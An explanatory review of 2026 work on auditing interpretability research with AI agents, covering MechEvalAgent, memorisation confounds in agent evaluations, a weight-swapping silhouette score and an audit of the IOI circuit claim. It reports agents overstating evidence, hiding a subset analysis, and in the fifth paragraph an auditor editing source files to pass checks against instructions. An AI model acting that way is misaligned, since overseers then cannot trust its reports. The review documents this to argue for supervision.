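Careful wording does not help if the report misdescribes the experiment. *The Story is Not the Science* (Bai, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2026) presents MechEvalAgent, an AI system that reruns interpretability studies instead of only reading them. It receives the plan, the report, the code, the data and a guide to running the code. It then uses yes-or-no checklists to check whether the conclusions match the results, whether a fresh run reproduces them, and whether the findings hold for new data or another model. The agent that repeats the experiment cannot see the report, so it cannot copy the expected numbers. A separate agent compares the results.

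Bai and colleagues tested the system on 30 studies. In ten, an AI agent tried to replicate a published result, and in another ten it worked on an open question, such as which circuit handles sarcasm. The last ten were code repositories by human researchers. In a replication involving IOI, the agent wrote that the evidence "strongly supports" its hypothesis, but the circuit kept −4.2% of the model's logit difference, which means that on average it slightly preferred the wrong name. In another replication, the agent calculated a correlation on only the first 20 examples and didn't disclose this. It reported a value of 0.66, while the full dataset gave 0.72.

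Human experts used the same checklists and found 87 problems. MechEvalAgent found 67 of these and 51 others. It agreed with the experts on more than 80% of the items. Agreement averaged only about 45% for versions that could read only the report, or could read the code but not run it. Those versions tended to mark items as failed, so part of the drop may come from how they treated items they could not check.

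Not all of the 51 extra problems are errors that the experts overlooked. MechEvalAgent assessed each study three times, and an item counted as failed if any run failed it, whereas one expert assessed each study once. Much of the disagreement also concerned repeated blocks of code, which are untidy but do not make a conclusion false. Over 90% of the studies failed at least one reproducibility check, but that does not make their conclusions false either, since a missing software package was enough to fail. The experts, who were among the paper's authors, did rate the system's assessments above 4.7 out of 5.

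An automated auditor also needs supervision. In early runs, the system sometimes edited the source files to justify a pass, although its instructions forbade this. Bai and colleagues then restricted its file access and monitored changes. The experts also found 20 problems that it missed, including a reported effect that came from one translation task instead of the average over all tasks.

### Agents that may already know the answer

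AI agents also explain circuits, and one way to evaluate them is to compare their explanations with published ones. Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) did this for six published circuit analyses in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*. They gave an agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 the components of each circuit, and it examined attention patterns, ran patching experiments and proposed a role for each component. GPT-5 then judged whether these roles matched the published ones. The agent did fairly well, but no better overall than a simpler system that received a fixed set of results and answered in one step.

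When Haklay and colleagues asked Claude about the IOI circuit without letting it run any experiments, it listed specific heads and their functions from memory. This knowledge had not been obvious from the agent's work, because the agent never mentioned recognising the task, mostly avoided the paper's terminology, and gave imperfect answers. For other tasks, Claude could often guess a plausible mechanism from the prompts alone.

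To separate memory from evidence, Haklay and colleagues mixed each experimental result with a randomly shuffled version of itself:

(1 − α) · original + α · shuffled.

An agent that relied only on memory would do equally well at every α. Accuracy on IOI fell substantially once α exceeded 0.7, so the agent did use the results. Below 0.7, accuracy hardly changed, perhaps because the agent filled the gaps from memory or because the largest values still stood out from the noise.

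The published labels can be wrong as well. An earlier study labeled one head in Pythia-160M a previous-token head, but on 150 samples of ordinary text, the head attended most to the previous token only 42% of the time. The label might still fit the original IOI prompts. An agent that rejected the label would lose points whether or not it fits those prompts.

Haklay and colleagues therefore propose a score that needs no published answer. If two attention heads have the same function, exchanging their weights should barely change the model's predictions. They exchange the weights that determine where the heads attend (QK) and, separately, those that determine what the heads write (OV). The distance between two heads is

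½ (√JSD_QK + √JSD_OV),

where JSD, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, measures how much the predictions change. A good grouping puts heads close to others in their own group and far from those in other groups. The silhouette score summarises this on a scale from −1 to 1.

Across five tasks, random groupings scored between −0.28 and −0.18, the published ones between 0.02 and 0.21, and the agent's averages between −0.13 and 0.07. On four of the tasks, groupings with higher scores also tended to agree more with the published ones. The score can therefore help choose between several runs of an agent, but it tests only the grouping, so an agent could sort the heads perfectly and still describe every group wrongly. Two heads that hardly affect the task would also seem interchangeable, whatever each does.

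Circuits that are correct by construction avoid the memory problem in another way. In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) labelled the 163 components of 84 InterpBench circuits, leaving out IOI. Their agent chose the right one of five role labels for up to 79% of the components, depending on the language model behind it. Always guessing the most common label would score 44%. The agent's descriptions of the whole task were right in up to 83% of cases. The stronger models usually formed reasonable hypotheses but then failed to test them properly, because their plans were incomplete or their code did not run. But many InterpBench models share the same circuit, so the 84 cases contain far fewer distinct problems.

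### When two published papers disagree

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) argues that peer review is not enough, using a disagreement between two peer-reviewed papers as its example. The papers, from 2023 and 2024, studied small networks trained on group operations, such as combining two rearrangements of five objects, and reached contradictory conclusions about the algorithm the networks had learned. A third paper later found that both were partly right, but that their experiments differed too much for the results to be compared directly.

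In such a case, an auditor needs to know which experiment each part of a claim depends on. Lan and colleagues propose recording this, down to individual plots and assumptions, so that readers can see which conclusions are affected if one is wrong. They also want a public platform for replications, negative results and small corrections, which are now scattered across forums and chat servers. They had not yet recruited users or tested the platform. They warn that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour, and suggest keeping any guidelines minimal and open to revision.

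### Auditing one sentence about IOI

An individual reader can trace a claim in the same way. Wang and colleagues write, "We discover a circuit in GPT-2 small that implements IOI."

1. The claim. "A circuit" leaves room for others, so the sentence does not say that this one is unique. "Implements" is the strong word. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a 2026 review, asks whether the components behind a behaviour are necessary, sufficient and specific to it, and a reader could take "implements" to mean all three.

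2. The estimand. The main experiment compares the average logit difference of the circuit with that of the full model, over prompts from 15 templates. Wang and colleagues mean-ablated every head output outside the circuit and left the MLP layers alone.

3. The evidence. The circuit keeps 87% of the logit difference, which is evidence at the level of intervention that these heads are nearly sufficient under this ablation. The evidence for completeness is weaker, because the greedy search found large gaps between circuit and model.

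4. The assumptions. One is that the heads do the work without much help from the rest of the model. This is doubtful, because the model could no longer perform the task when Wang and colleagues knocked out all the MLP layers after the first. Another is that the replacement values are neutral, but the score changes with the type of ablation. A third is that the templates represent the task, and the circuit behaves quite differently from the model when the prompt also repeats "Mary".

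5. The missing control. *Case Studies*, an online collection of audits, rates the IOI claim "causally suggestive" and lists specificity as untested. *The Neuroscience Lens*, from the same site, suggests a double dissociation. One would ablate the IOI heads and the Greater-Than heads in turn, and measure both tasks each time. If the circuits are specific, each ablation should mainly harm its own task. Li and Subramani found little specificity of this kind, but they used automatically discovered circuits, not this one. The Greater-Than circuit also contains MLP layers, which many tasks need, so it would be fairer to ablate only its heads.

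6. The wording that survives. "On prompts from 15 IOI templates, 26 attention heads at specified positions preserve 87% of GPT-2 Small's average logit difference when we replace all other head outputs with their means over prompts with three unrelated names and leave the MLP layers intact."
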